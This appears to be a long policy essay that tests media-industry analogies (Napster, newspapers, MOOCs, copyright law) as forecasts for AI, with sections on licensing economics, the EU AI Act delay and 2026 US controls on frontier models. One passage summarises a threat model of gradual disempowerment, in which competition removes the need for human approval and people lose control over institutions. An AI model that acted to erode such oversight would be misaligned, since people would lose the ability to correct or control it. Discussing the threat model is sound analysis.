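While these cases continued, the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee asked Christian Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, what the law should be. He argued in a December 2025 study that paying people for books they have already written cannot increase the number of those books, so payment helps society only if it leads to new work. AI companies need new work because a model trained only on old material goes out of date.

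Creators may well produce less if they expect no payment. Peukert cites several studies of stock photography sites. In one, uploads fell by roughly 20% after a site released its pictures for commercial AI use. None of the studies could establish why people stopped contributing, and photographers on these sites may behave differently from novelists or newspapers.

Peukert's model starts with the value of AI to its users, *A*:

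*A* = σ^γ × *D* × μ^m

*D* is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of it that companies may use for training. Freshness, μ, is the number of new works each year divided by the number needed to replace outdated ones, capped at 1. The exponents γ and *m* set how much missing works and stale works reduce the value.

As an invented example, suppose a tenth of 1,000 works go out of date each year, so creators must make 100 new ones. Without payment they make 80, so μ is 0.8. If *m* is 0.5, the value of AI falls to 89% of what it could be. If owners may also withdraw their works and a fifth of the stock disappears, then with γ at 1.5 the value falls to 64%. Users' benefit depends on the square of *A*, so it falls to about 41%.

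A royalty on AI companies' revenue can pay for the 20 missing works. Once enough new works are being made, a higher royalty makes AI more expensive without adding to freshness, so the best rate for society is the lowest one that achieves this. The table gives Peukert's estimates of the combined yearly benefit to users, AI companies and creators, after costs.

| Policy | What AI companies may train on | Who gets paid | Total benefit a year |
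|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | Everything | Creators, at a rate an authority sets | $98.8 billion |
| Licensing market | Works whose owners agree | Creators, at a negotiated rate | $84.6 billion |
| Exception to copyright | Everything | Nobody | $79.8 billion |
| Exception with opt-out | Everything except works whose owners object | Nobody | $73.9 billion |

The last row is close to current EU law for commercial companies, so Peukert ranks the existing approach lowest. Most of the statutory licence's advantage comes from consumers, who gain $96.7 billion under it and $54.9 billion under a licensing market. Creators would be about $32.2 billion ahead in a licensing market but only $3 million ahead under the statutory licence, because the roughly $2.2 billion they would receive from it would barely cover the cost of the extra works.

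These figures depend on licences being very expensive in a negotiated market. By Peukert's own formulas, they imply that AI companies would pay creators about 96% of their revenue in that market, compared with about half under the statutory licence. Spotify, which sells almost nothing except other people's recordings, pays out about 70%. If negotiated royalties were closer to half, most of the price difference between the two systems would disappear. That would leave the stronger part of the argument, which is that a market leaves out works whose owners nobody can find or afford to negotiate with. Peukert warns that the numbers only illustrate the model and are not policy advice.

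### What Parliament's committee wanted instead

The committee did not follow Peukert's main recommendation. The non-binding resolution it sent to the full Parliament in February 2026 calls for voluntary collective licences in each sector. Under the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), copyright owners could still set their own price or refuse AI companies altogether, neither of which a statutory licence would allow. The committee also opposed letting AI companies buy one global licence for a flat fee.

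Two of its other proposals would strengthen owners' bargaining position. If an AI company did not disclose its training data, courts would presume that it had used the owner's work unless the company proved otherwise. The committee also asked the European Commission to look for a way to pay owners for past uses. Peukert considers such payments irrelevant because they cannot bring about new work.

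Rights holders have reasons to distrust a rate set by an authority. The American rate for piano rolls and records stayed at two cents for almost 70 years, and a single rate suits neither a daily newspaper nor an old novel well. Peukert's results also justify some of their distrust, since his best policy leaves creators barely better off than without it. But a voluntary system favours large owners. OpenAI can make a deal with News Corp, but it has little reason to negotiate with a rural weekly newspaper. The committee's collective licences would work only if enough small owners joined them.

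### Did they learn, or were the defendants richer?

One explanation for the quicker deals is that the industries remembered Napster. The labels' earlier suits against listeners achieved little, and this time they have sued AI companies but not the companies' users. Klay, a music start-up that sought permission before it launched, had licences from all three major labels by November 2025. These deals are the best evidence that the labels changed, because they didn't settle a lawsuit and the start-ups that Michael Carrier's interviewees described got nothing comparable.

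Warner licensed Suno, while Universal and Sony sued it again. All three went through the same history, so memory of it cannot explain the difference. People also drew different lessons from that history. In 2023, Universal's Michael Nash cited Napster as a warning to companies that copy first and negotiate later, which is a reason to sue them.

Money explains more of the pattern. Napster raised about $15 million from venture investors in 2000 and had almost no revenue. Suno raised $250 million in the week before it settled with Warner. Anthropic announced a $13 billion investment the same week it agreed to pay the authors. A company with that much money can pay for past copying and still afford a licence, and its investors have a strong reason to want the lawsuits to end.

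The pattern of licensing deals also fits how much AI companies needed each kind of work. News publishers, who produce something new every day, got deals earliest. Book authors, whose old titles anyone can buy second-hand and scan, received one large payment for piracy and comparatively few licensing deals. Governments that tried to make platforms pay for news ran into the same limit, because platforms would pay little for news they could do without.

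Legal uncertainty probably also pushed both sides toward settling. The labels had little reason to compromise with Napster because they won a court order against it within eight months of suing. When Universal licensed Udio, two judges had recently sided with AI developers on training, but Anthropic had also just agreed to pay $1.5 billion for pirated copies, so either side could have lost badly. Universal and Sony later added a claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's download protection, which moved their case closer to the piracy issue on which authors had won against Anthropic.

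A final ruling that training needs no licence would help show whether the deals came from the lessons of Napster or from money and legal risk. If labels had learned from Napster, they would keep offering licences to services people like, even with less power to demand payment. If money and legal risk produced the deals, AI companies would stop paying for old recordings and books and keep paying only for what they could not get elsewhere, such as future news coverage.

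## How far can the media comparison be trusted as a forecast?

In 2012, ten years before ChatGPT, a well-known writer about the internet used the fate of the record labels to predict what would happen to universities. Enough time has passed to check that prediction, and it is a fairer test of the comparison than the media industries themselves because nobody knew the outcome for universities when it was made.

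### "Our MP3"

A massive open online course (MOOC) combines recorded lectures with computer-marked tests, so one professor can teach any number of people. In *Napster, Udacity, and the Academy*, Clay Shirky (2012) compared the MOOC to the MP3, and Udacity, a start-up that offered such courses free, to Napster. In *Higher education*, a shorter version for *The Guardian*, he named music, books, newspapers and television as the precedents.

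According to Times Higher Education's *THE Scholarly Web* (2013), Shirky, who taught at New York University, expected MOOCs to unbundle universities rather than replace them, and mainly to benefit people whom universities served badly or shut out. That forecast was more careful than his line that universities were "probably going to screw this up as badly as the music people did". Holbo (2013), in *Shirky, Udacity and the University*, listed teaching, research, social life and credentials as the parts of the bundle.

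One of Shirky's claims was specific enough to check. Colgate University's *Napster, Udacity, and the Academy* reproduces a passage in which Shirky wrote that open courses would raise quality and improve certification faster than traditional institutions could cut costs or take more students.

Aaron Bady, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, replied in Inside Higher Ed that teaching is so unlike music that the comparison misleads more than it informs. Academics were glad to give their product away, which record labels had refused to do, and MIT had already put its course materials online for free. Bady also warned that people who want a free course may not be willing to pay for one.

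### What happened to the free courses

Harvard and MIT founded edX, one of the largest MOOC platforms, in May 2012, six months before Shirky's post. Two of the most famous incumbents were therefore among the first to adopt the new technology. In *The MOOC Pivot*, Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) analysed every course the two universities had run on edX up to May 2018, which together had 12.67 million registrations from 5.63 million people.

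About half of those who registered for a course never opened it. The number of new learners peaked at 1.1 million in 2015–16 and had fallen to 500,000 two years later. Of the people who first signed up in 2012–13, 38% took another course the following year, compared with only about 10% of those who first signed up in 2016–17.

The courses also did little for the people Shirky most expected them to help. In 2017–18, countries that the United Nations rates "very high" on human development accounted for 56% of enrolments and 69% of certificates. Countries in its lowest category accounted for 3% of enrolments and 1% of certificates.

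Completion rates were low throughout, but in Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente's data they differed widely between people who paid for a certificate and people who did not.

| | 2013–14 | 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolments in which the learner opened the course | 1,219,030 | 980,589 |
| Share who completed it | 5% | 3% |
| Learners who paid for the certificate track | 6,790 | 46,326 |
| Share of paying learners who completed | 44% | 46% |
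| Completions by learners who had not paid | 57,282 | 9,329 |

By 2017–18, paying learners made up less than 5% of the total but about 70% of those who finished. People who pay are more determined to begin with, so the fee may not be why they finished. But edX had stopped giving free certificates by then, and completions by people who did not pay fell by more than four-fifths. Many of the non-paying learners had apparently wanted the certificate as well as the lectures.

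The MOOC platforms looked for paying customers. Udacity had started an online master's degree with Georgia Tech in 2013, and by late 2018 every major MOOC provider had a similar plan. A master's in accounting from Indiana cost $21,000 and an MBA from Illinois $22,000. Such degrees cost a half or a quarter as much as typical American online professional degrees, but they were still degrees awarded by universities. Shirky had expected the university bundle to split into single courses, as the album had split into songs, but the platforms combined single courses into degrees.

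All three of the best-known platforms have since changed hands or merged:

- Udacity moved from consumer courses to corporate training, according to Consulting.us' *Accenture to acquire edtech firm Udacity* (2024). The consultancy Accenture completed its purchase in May 2024.
- Harvard and MIT sold edX in 2021 for $800 million to the online education company 2U, which went bankrupt three years later, as The Tech's *Former MIT-owned edX’s parent company goes bankrupt* (2024) reported. 2U had about $945 million in long-term debt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Owner of edX Online Courses 2U Files Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2024). It left bankruptcy as a private company that September, and the education analyst Phil Hill was writing about layoffs there in August 2026.
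- Coursera merged with its rival Udemy in May 2026. Savla (2026), in *Coursera’s Udemy deal accelerates shift towards enterprise learning*, reports that analysts expect the combined company to earn about $1.2 billion this year, half of it from businesses.

The platforms' troubles don't refute Shirky by themselves, since Napster failed too and still changed what people expected from music. Shirky was right that online study would spread, and The Scholarly Kitchen (2015) credited him with seeing that it continued after the excitement over MOOCs had faded. But the platforms had to sell the universities' own product, the degree, to make money from students, and that counts against the forecast.

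### What the comparison missed

Someone who downloads a song has everything the record shop was selling, but someone who watches a course of lectures may have learned the subject and still have nothing that an employer will accept in place of a degree. Several readers made this point under Holbo's post in January 2013. One of them, Tim Worstall, wrote that MOOCs would have little effect if the existing issuers kept control of the credentials that society cares about. That was a better forecast than Shirky's, and it came from looking at what universities sell rather than at what had happened to record labels.

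Coursera's current sales pitch fits Worstall's view. Its chief executive, Greg Hart, told Axios that Coursera and Udemy can offer credentials that employers can use as proof of skill (*Coursera, Udemy complete merger to build AI-era skills giant*, 2026). The company has more than 290 million learners, so free or cheap online teaching clearly found an audience, but it did not take the universities' customers.

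Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente wrote that new education technologies are rarely disruptive, because existing cultures and systems "domesticate" them, and suggested that the same might apply to AI. This is also a forecast from a single case, and it could go wrong in the way Shirky's did.

Hedges argues the opposite in *Higher Education's Napster Moment*. Hedges is an art professor whose band had a major-label contract when the music business collapsed. The paper compares universities' use of AI-detection software to the labels' lawsuits against their own fans. Many universities have since dropped the detectors, a change Hedges calls "the iTunes moment".

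The comparison with lawsuits is loose, but Hedges points out that AI, unlike MOOCs, can write the essays and sit through the online course. Employers value a degree as evidence that the graduate could do the work, and that evidence is weaker if software might have done it. MOOCs copied the lectures but left universities with the credential, which protected them. AI threatens that credential, so universities' success against MOOCs is poor evidence that they will be safe from AI.

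### Disruptive innovation and its 77 cases

Many forecasts about incumbents rely on a general theory rather than on one industry's history. Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen set out the best-known theory in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). In his account, good companies keep improving their products for their most profitable customers, until the products do more than most customers need. A newcomer then offers something simpler and cheaper to customers at the bottom of the market, or to people who had bought nothing before. The established companies could match it but don't, because the margins look too small. The newcomer's product improves and eventually takes the main market too.

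Coursera's founders had a similar plan. They meant to turn people without access to higher education into paying learners, but most of those people never came or did not return.

In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested Christensen's theory against 77 cases from two of his own books. They surveyed and interviewed at least one expert on each case and did not mention the theory until the end of each conversation.

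| Element of the theory | Cases that fit, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their product | 53 |
| The product had outrun what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents were able to respond but did not | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

If the four elements were unrelated, we would expect four or five cases to have all of them by chance. Seven cases do, which is only slightly more and gives little support to a theory in which each step is supposed to lead to the next.

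Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) objected that King and Baatartogtokh read the theory very literally. The objection has some merit, because only 17 cases had the second element, so at most 17 could have had all four. A looser version without that element would probably fit more cases. But Christensen's argument needed it, because customers would have had less reason to accept a worse product if the old one did not yet meet their needs.

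The experts' explanations for the other cases are more useful than the score. Some incumbents had no realistic way to respond. Christensen thought national postal services could have protected themselves by offering e-mail, but an expert pointed out that their managers had little control even over prices and working practices. Regulation sometimes both restricted and protected incumbents. The American Bar Association limited how much of a law degree could be online, and a school that ignored the limit risked its accreditation. In at least 30% of cases, newcomers did well partly because there were so many of them. Thousands of start-ups tried every business model they could think of and most failed, but the few survivors made the incumbents look slow.

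Christensen's own forecasts had a mixed record. In one early article, he and a co-author warned that disk-drive makers were putting themselves at risk by ignoring 1.8-inch drives. A manager at one of the companies publicly disagreed and was right. King and Baatartogtokh concluded that the theory is a good warning against short-sighted management but does not predict what most companies will do.

### Cases chosen because something went wrong

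Christensen wanted to explain why great companies fail, so he collected failures. Even so, the experts thought that incumbents had not floundered in 29 of the 77 cases. People who write about Napster and newspapers choose their cases in a similar way, returning to those industries because so much money disappeared. An industry that absorbed a new technology without much trouble rarely becomes a warning to others. Few people predicting what AI will do to an institution cite the film studios, which fought the home video recorder up to the Supreme Court, lost in 1984, and then earned a fortune from selling and renting tapes.

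Studying only the industries that suffered most makes disruption look more common than it is. It can also make a harmless response look like the cause of the damage. Suppose 100 industries face a threatening technology. Sixty fight it, 40 make deals early, and half of each group loses most of its revenue. A writer who studies only the 50 losers will find that 30 of them fought, and could easily conclude that fighting ruined them, although the industries that made deals did just as badly.

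The three media industries also aren't independent pieces of evidence. They faced the same technology in the same years, and Google, Apple and Amazon were involved in all three.

### Do analogies help people forecast at all?

Forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether people predict better when they use analogies systematically. In a structured analogy, experts list past cases, rate how similar each one is to the situation being forecast, and match each case's outcome to one of its possible outcomes. Someone else then works out the forecast from their answers, so the experts can't adjust it to fit their existing beliefs.

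Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Experts using their unaided judgement were right 32% of the time. Structured analogies raised this to 46%, and working together did not improve accuracy. Among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, 60% of forecasts were correct.

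The conflicts included a nurses' strike, a hostile takeover bid and a disguised version of a 1970s border dispute between Iraq and Syria. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007), which covers a companion study by the same researchers, says that participants chose among three to six possible decisions. Guessing would have been right 28% of the time, and students were right 29% of the time. Experts were right in 28% of the forecasts they felt surest about, compared with 41% of those they felt least sure about.

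These results favour using analogies carefully, but they fall well short of supporting a forecast about AI. There were only eight conflicts, each ended by a decision of a few identifiable people, and the experimenters had already narrowed the possible outcomes to a short list. The 60% figure may partly be a selection effect, because the experts who could think of two good analogies may have known more or had easier conflicts to predict. Those experts also had direct experience of their closest analogy, whereas nobody has run an institution through anything very close to AI.

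A later test was less encouraging. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (2014), Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues asked 55 experts to predict how many people would take part in two government schemes in an EU country, a laptop subsidy for students and internet-safety training for parents. This is closer to asking how far AI will spread. A simplified version of structured analogies, in which the experts made the final forecasts themselves, improved accuracy by only 8.4% over unaided judgement. The experts thought of about one analogy each on average.

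Group discussion improved accuracy by 54.4%, which conflicts with Green and Armstrong's finding on collaboration. But there was only one discussion group, five people who met for three hours in a restaurant, so the result may be weak evidence about groups in general.

### A worked example

The method is still useful for finding out what a forecast depends on. One example is the question of whether universities will lose most of their teaching income within twenty years of ChatGPT's release. The table lists four past cases, with invented similarity ratings out of ten from two imaginary forecasters. One thinks the credential is what matters, and the other gives more weight to AI's ability to do the coursework.

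| Past case | What happened to incumbents | Rating if the credential matters most | Rating if AI's ability matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded music | Kept their position, lost much of their income | 4 | 5 |
| Newspapers | Lost most of their main income | 2 | 8 |
| Books | Kept their position and most of their income | 5 | 3 |
| Universities and MOOCs | Kept their position and most of their income | 9 | 4 |

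A simple way to get a forecast is to add up the ratings behind each outcome and divide by 20, the total in each column. The forecaster who stresses the credential gives 14 points, or a 70% chance, to universities keeping most of their income, and a 10% chance to their losing most of it. The forecaster who stresses AI's ability gives 35% to keeping it and 40% to losing it. The two disagree about the most likely outcome even though they agree on everything that happened in the past.

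The forecast also depends on which cases are included. If the first forecaster had considered only the three media industries, as most people who cite Napster do, the estimated chance of universities losing most of their income would have been 18% instead of 10%, even with the same ratings.

These percentages show that the disagreement is about whether employers will keep trusting degrees when AI can do the coursework, but none of them is a real probability. Employers' hiring decisions over the next few years will be better evidence on this question than any further study of Napster.

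### Where AI differs from file-sharing

File-sharing made copies of existing songs free, but it could not produce new ones. The labels could still withhold the recordings listeners wanted, so Spotify had to accept their terms. Generative AI makes new text, pictures and music cheap to produce, so an institution gains less bargaining power from having a large stock of them. Other things remain scarce, such as unpublished facts, legal permission to do something, and a person who will answer for a mistake. An institution that supplies these can bargain much as the labels did, but one that mainly produces competent routine documents has little bargaining power.

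AI companies also have more money than Napster did. A court order was enough to finish Napster, while Anthropic could pay its settlement with authors and keep operating. Newspapers' dealings with Google and Meta are therefore a better guide than Napster to how most institutions will bargain with AI companies. Google and Meta were far richer than the publishers, who did well only when the platform could not easily do without them or a government stopped it from walking away.

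Recorded music took fifteen years to reach its lowest point, and newspaper advertising fell over a similar period. The labels could survive the failure of their 2001 services, pressplay and MusicNet, because people were still buying CDs. Institutions may have less time to learn from a bad first attempt at AI. Students who began a four-year American degree just before ChatGPT came out graduated in 2026, so universities have had time to see one class through.

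Mistakes in the media industries were often reversible. The labels withheld recordings from each other's services in 2001 but could still license them to Apple in 2003, and Google News reopened in Spain after being closed for more than seven years. A closed newsroom is harder to bring back, because its reporters have found other work and its readers have lost the habit of reading it. An office that hands its junior work to AI may face a similar problem. If it later finds that the system makes serious errors, it may have nobody left with the experience to catch them, since senior staff learned the job by doing the junior work.

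The largest difference is that AI can do some of an institution's own work, such as writing, teaching, marking essays and programming. Napster could not find singers or produce records, and Craigslist took over newspapers' advertisements but not their reporting. AI also enters institutions through their own members, often before anyone in charge has made a decision about it. A record label could refuse to license its music to Napster, but a university has no similar way to stop students from using AI on their own phones. Accommodating AI is therefore less a matter of signing a contract than of finding out how members already use it.

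Some of the differences may help incumbents rather than speed up their disruption. An incumbent that can use AI for its own work may gain from it in a way no record label could have gained from Napster, and may end up stronger than its competitors.

### Normal technology or gradual disempowerment?

How much these differences matter depends on what kind of technology AI is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect very large effects, but over decades. They distinguish inventing better AI methods from building products and from adopting those products, and argue that adoption can go no faster than people, organisations and laws can change.

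Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the electric motor. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with a motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned the whole factory around the new source of power. Clark Gilbert's research showed a similar mistake at newspapers that put print articles on a website and had the print staff sell the advertising. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the media record is a reasonable guide to AI, and institutions should have time to recover from a poor start.

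The essay's argument is about adoption, so the rapid improvement in AI models since the essay appeared does not refute it. A university can take as long to change its examinations for an excellent model as for a mediocre one. If institutions began reorganising themselves around AI within a few years, that would be strong evidence against the argument. The argument is also weaker wherever AI can do the reorganising, since an electric motor could not.

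Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), also assume that change comes in small steps rather than a sudden machine takeover, but they expect the steps to add up to something much worse. Governments, companies and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, customers and audiences. Each time AI replaces some of that participation, an institution has a little less reason to serve them. Competition makes it hard for any one institution to hold back, and people who lose influence in one area find it harder to defend their influence in others. A population that no longer matters to the economy, for example, may find it harder to make its government listen. Eventually people might be unable to reverse the process.

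Both papers accept gradual change, so slow adoption would not by itself settle their disagreement, which is about what people will be doing after the change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI, which would keep people in control. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to gradually eliminate that role, because an organisation that waits for human approval will lose to one that does not.

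Media history offers some support for the worry about competition. When Schibsted and Gannett separated their classified websites from their newspapers, the owners did well but the journalists did not. Revenue would be a poor measure of the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe, since an institution could prosper while needing fewer and fewer people. But the classified websites still depended on human buyers and sellers, who could leave for a better site. The media industries always needed human customers, so their history cannot show what happens when an institution no longer does.

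## Are regulators of AI repeating the pattern?

Lawmakers who tried to keep up with digital media are a better model for how AI regulators will behave than record labels and newspapers are, because regulators sell nothing that AI could make cheaper. In the 1990s the US Congress passed two laws to prepare copyright for digital copying. One turned out not to cover MP3 players, and Congress let the industries affected by the other decide many of its terms.

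### A law for tape machines meets the Rio

Digital tape recorders alarmed the record labels in the late 1980s because the machines could make copies of copies with almost no loss of sound quality. Congress responded with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which required anyone who sold a "digital audio recording device" to pay a royalty on it and build in a system that let people copy an original recording but blocked copies of the copy.

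Diamond Multimedia's Rio was a portable player about the size of a cassette, and it held roughly an hour of music as MP3 files. The RIAA sued in October 1998 to stop Diamond from selling it. The case depended on a chain of definitions, which O’Scannlain (1999), in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, worked through for the Ninth Circuit:

1. A recording device had to have the primary purpose of copying digital music recordings.
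2. A digital music recording was an object that held only sounds and material incidental to them, such as a compact disc or a tape.
3. The Rio copied songs from a computer's hard drive. Hard drives also hold programs, so they were not digital music recordings.
4. The computer was not a recording device either, because its primary purpose was to run programs.

The RIAA also argued that the Rio indirectly copied music sent over the internet. That argument failed too, because the player could not record directly from the internet, as Computerworld's *Diamond wins MP3 court victory* reported.

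The trial judge had worried that any manufacturer could escape the Act by passing music through a computer. O'Scannlain conceded this might be true, but wrote that the Act seemed "expressly designed to create this loophole". Diamond told the court that leaving out computers had been part of a compromise between industries, and that without it the computer industry would have fought the bill.

The copy controls would have achieved little on a Rio anyway, because MP3 files generally carried no copyright codes and the system would have treated them as originals.

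### Who wrote the Digital Millennium Copyright Act

Jessica Litman, a law professor at Michigan, attended many of the hearings on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 and later wrote a book about it. In her Senate testimony, *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act at 22*, Litman (2020) described the Act as a bargain between two groups. Film, music and software companies wanted a ban on breaking copy protection. Telecommunications companies wanted protection from liability for files their customers sent or posted.

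The copyright owners conceded that no court had held an online service liable for unknowingly carrying an infringing file. They still wanted to keep the threat of liability because it gave the services a reason to cooperate. Members of Congress refused to pass either half of the legislation without the other and told the two sides to negotiate. Under the resulting terms, a service is protected from liability if it removes a file when a copyright owner complains, even if the complaint has no merit. The people who had posted the files got a way to object because Senator John Ashcroft insisted on it.

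The ban on breaking copy protection did little to reduce piracy, but companies that made printer cartridges, garage-door openers and coffee machines tried to use it against competitors. Litman thinks it also encouraged labels and film studios to wait for better copy protection, which gave Apple, Amazon and Google time to take over online sales. Labels have since invoked the ban against Suno, claiming that it bypassed YouTube's download protection.

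The takedown system, by contrast, worked "surprisingly well" for years. Congress had imagined one person sending each complaint and another reading it. As the internet grew, large companies replaced both with software, which makes many mistakes and costs more than small services and independent artists can afford.

Litman's praise for the takedown system is more convincing because Litman criticises the whole method. *Toward a "New Deal" for Copyright in the Information Age*, a review of Litman's book in the *Michigan Law Review*, summarises the book's argument that a century of deference to industry compromises has made copyright law incomprehensible and unfair.

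These two laws suggest two predictions about AI. First, lawmakers will write rules around the features of the latest product, so the rules won't cover the next one. Second, the terms will suit whoever negotiated them and leave everyone else with the problems. The first prediction should hold less often where lawmakers set out a procedure, as they did for takedowns, instead of describing a product.

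### What the European Union postponed

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirements were scheduled to apply in stages. The most detailed ones cover "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and safety components in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage their risks, document how they work and make human oversight possible.

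The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable:

| Duty | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI output, for generative systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It did not delay the Act's bans on certain practices, its rules for general-purpose models or most of its transparency duties, as the law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. It did weaken one duty already in force, because companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough and only have to take measures to support that understanding.

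The official argument for the delay was that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both behind schedule. A standard sets out how a company can show that it has complied. Without one, each company has to work that out for itself, at greater cost and with no assurance that the authorities will agree. The European Commission first proposed linking the start dates to the availability of standards. The final law has fixed dates, which companies can plan around, but the same problem will return if the standards are late again.

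The argument is reasonable, but accepting it rewards governments for being late, since setting up the national authorities was their job. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus and ASML, had also publicly called for a two-year pause.

The EU clearly delayed, but its motive differed from that of the record labels, which held back music to protect CD sales. The EU had passed a law before it was ready to enforce it.

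The delay will also have effects after 2027. A supplier that lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling that type without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could still be on sale to private employers in 2030 without complying. Software changes often, so many systems will lose this exemption, but suppliers now have a reason to launch early and avoid large changes.

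The first prediction holds only moderately well in Europe. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act dealt with systems built for a particular purpose and had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers added those rules before the Act passed, without needing a lawsuit to reveal the gap. In 2026 they added a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not intended for this if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the supplier lacks adequate safeguards. Because the ban depends on what a system produces, it would probably also cover new kinds of image generators.

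### Thirty days of voluntary access

The United States acted after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of its hacking abilities.
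- The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
- The developer and the government together choose those partners, who can use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order states that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

Its test fits the first prediction well because it measures the ability that made Mythos alarming. Researchers at the think tank IAPS warned that officials could miss models that help with biological or nuclear weapons, or that speed up AI research. They also wanted the agency to consider models that companies use internally and never release.

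The companies had some influence on the terms. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May would have allowed the government 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited leading AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. The signed order was nearly identical apart from the shorter access period and a role for the Commerce Secretary. So far this resembles the bargaining of 1998, but the companies' success lasted only ten days.

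### Is access to a model an export?

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government was reportedly concerned that people could get around the models' safeguards.

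Commerce used a power to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. It cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the restriction to all foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether the law allows such a broad restriction.

The argument depends on the meaning of "release". Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it. But people who use Fable send questions and get answers, and never see the numbers that make up the model. Under the department's own rules, cloud computing is a service, and potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

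Commerce could reply that a foreign company with access to a model can copy it by distillation, which means training its own model on the first model's answers. The essay answers that people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, and the rules still exclude that version. It concludes that the letter's legal basis is "novel and uncertain". A Biden administration rule would have created a more fitting export category, for model weights, but the Trump administration had rescinded the rule in May 2025.

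The Rio case raised much the same problem of applying an old definition to a new product, but the consequences for the seller were very different. Judges refused to stop sales of the Rio, so Diamond could keep selling it for the eight months before the appeals court ruled, whereas Anthropic lost its market on the first evening. A small company sued the government over the letter on 23 June, but the dispute ended a week later. Officials let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June, then lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

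GovConWire reported that Anthropic had meanwhile made four commitments to the government, including access to models before their release. The government had thus improvised with an old power to get much the same access that the executive order called voluntary. Fortune (2026) noted during the talks that no outsider knew what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the officials.

### Licensing in all but name

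Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, and it told officials who the partners were. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, whose *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out the argument at length. No single step amounts to licensing, but together the steps let the government set the standard a model must meet, choose who gets it early and decide when the public can have it. OpenAI had just seen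 what happened to Anthropic, so its consent is weak evidence that the system is voluntary.

Conner has no sympathy for this administration, but writers with other politics reached the same view months earlier. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary approval system. Three days later, the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that the OpenAI case had settled whether the government was singling out Anthropic (*The US now has a de facto model licensing system*).

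The best objection is legal. An analysis in Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully require permits without a statute, and predicts that the courts would quickly stop it from trying. A company that refused might therefore win. But it would lose sales of its newest model while it waited for the judgment, and a model can be out of date within months. Conner's term therefore describes the companies' position accurately, however a court might eventually rule.

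The term "licensing" is too generous in one respect, because an ordinary licensing system has published criteria and a way to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, and in October Conner still could not determine which models it covered or who had seen it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this the worst version of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after the fact. Some people in the industry now miss the regulation they had under President Biden, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

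The second prediction therefore needs revising. The industries that wrote the 1998 Act could rely on its terms once it passed. AI companies helped shape the executive order, but the government could still act against any of them under a different law, which gives officials a great deal of leverage. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions, including over what its models may output.

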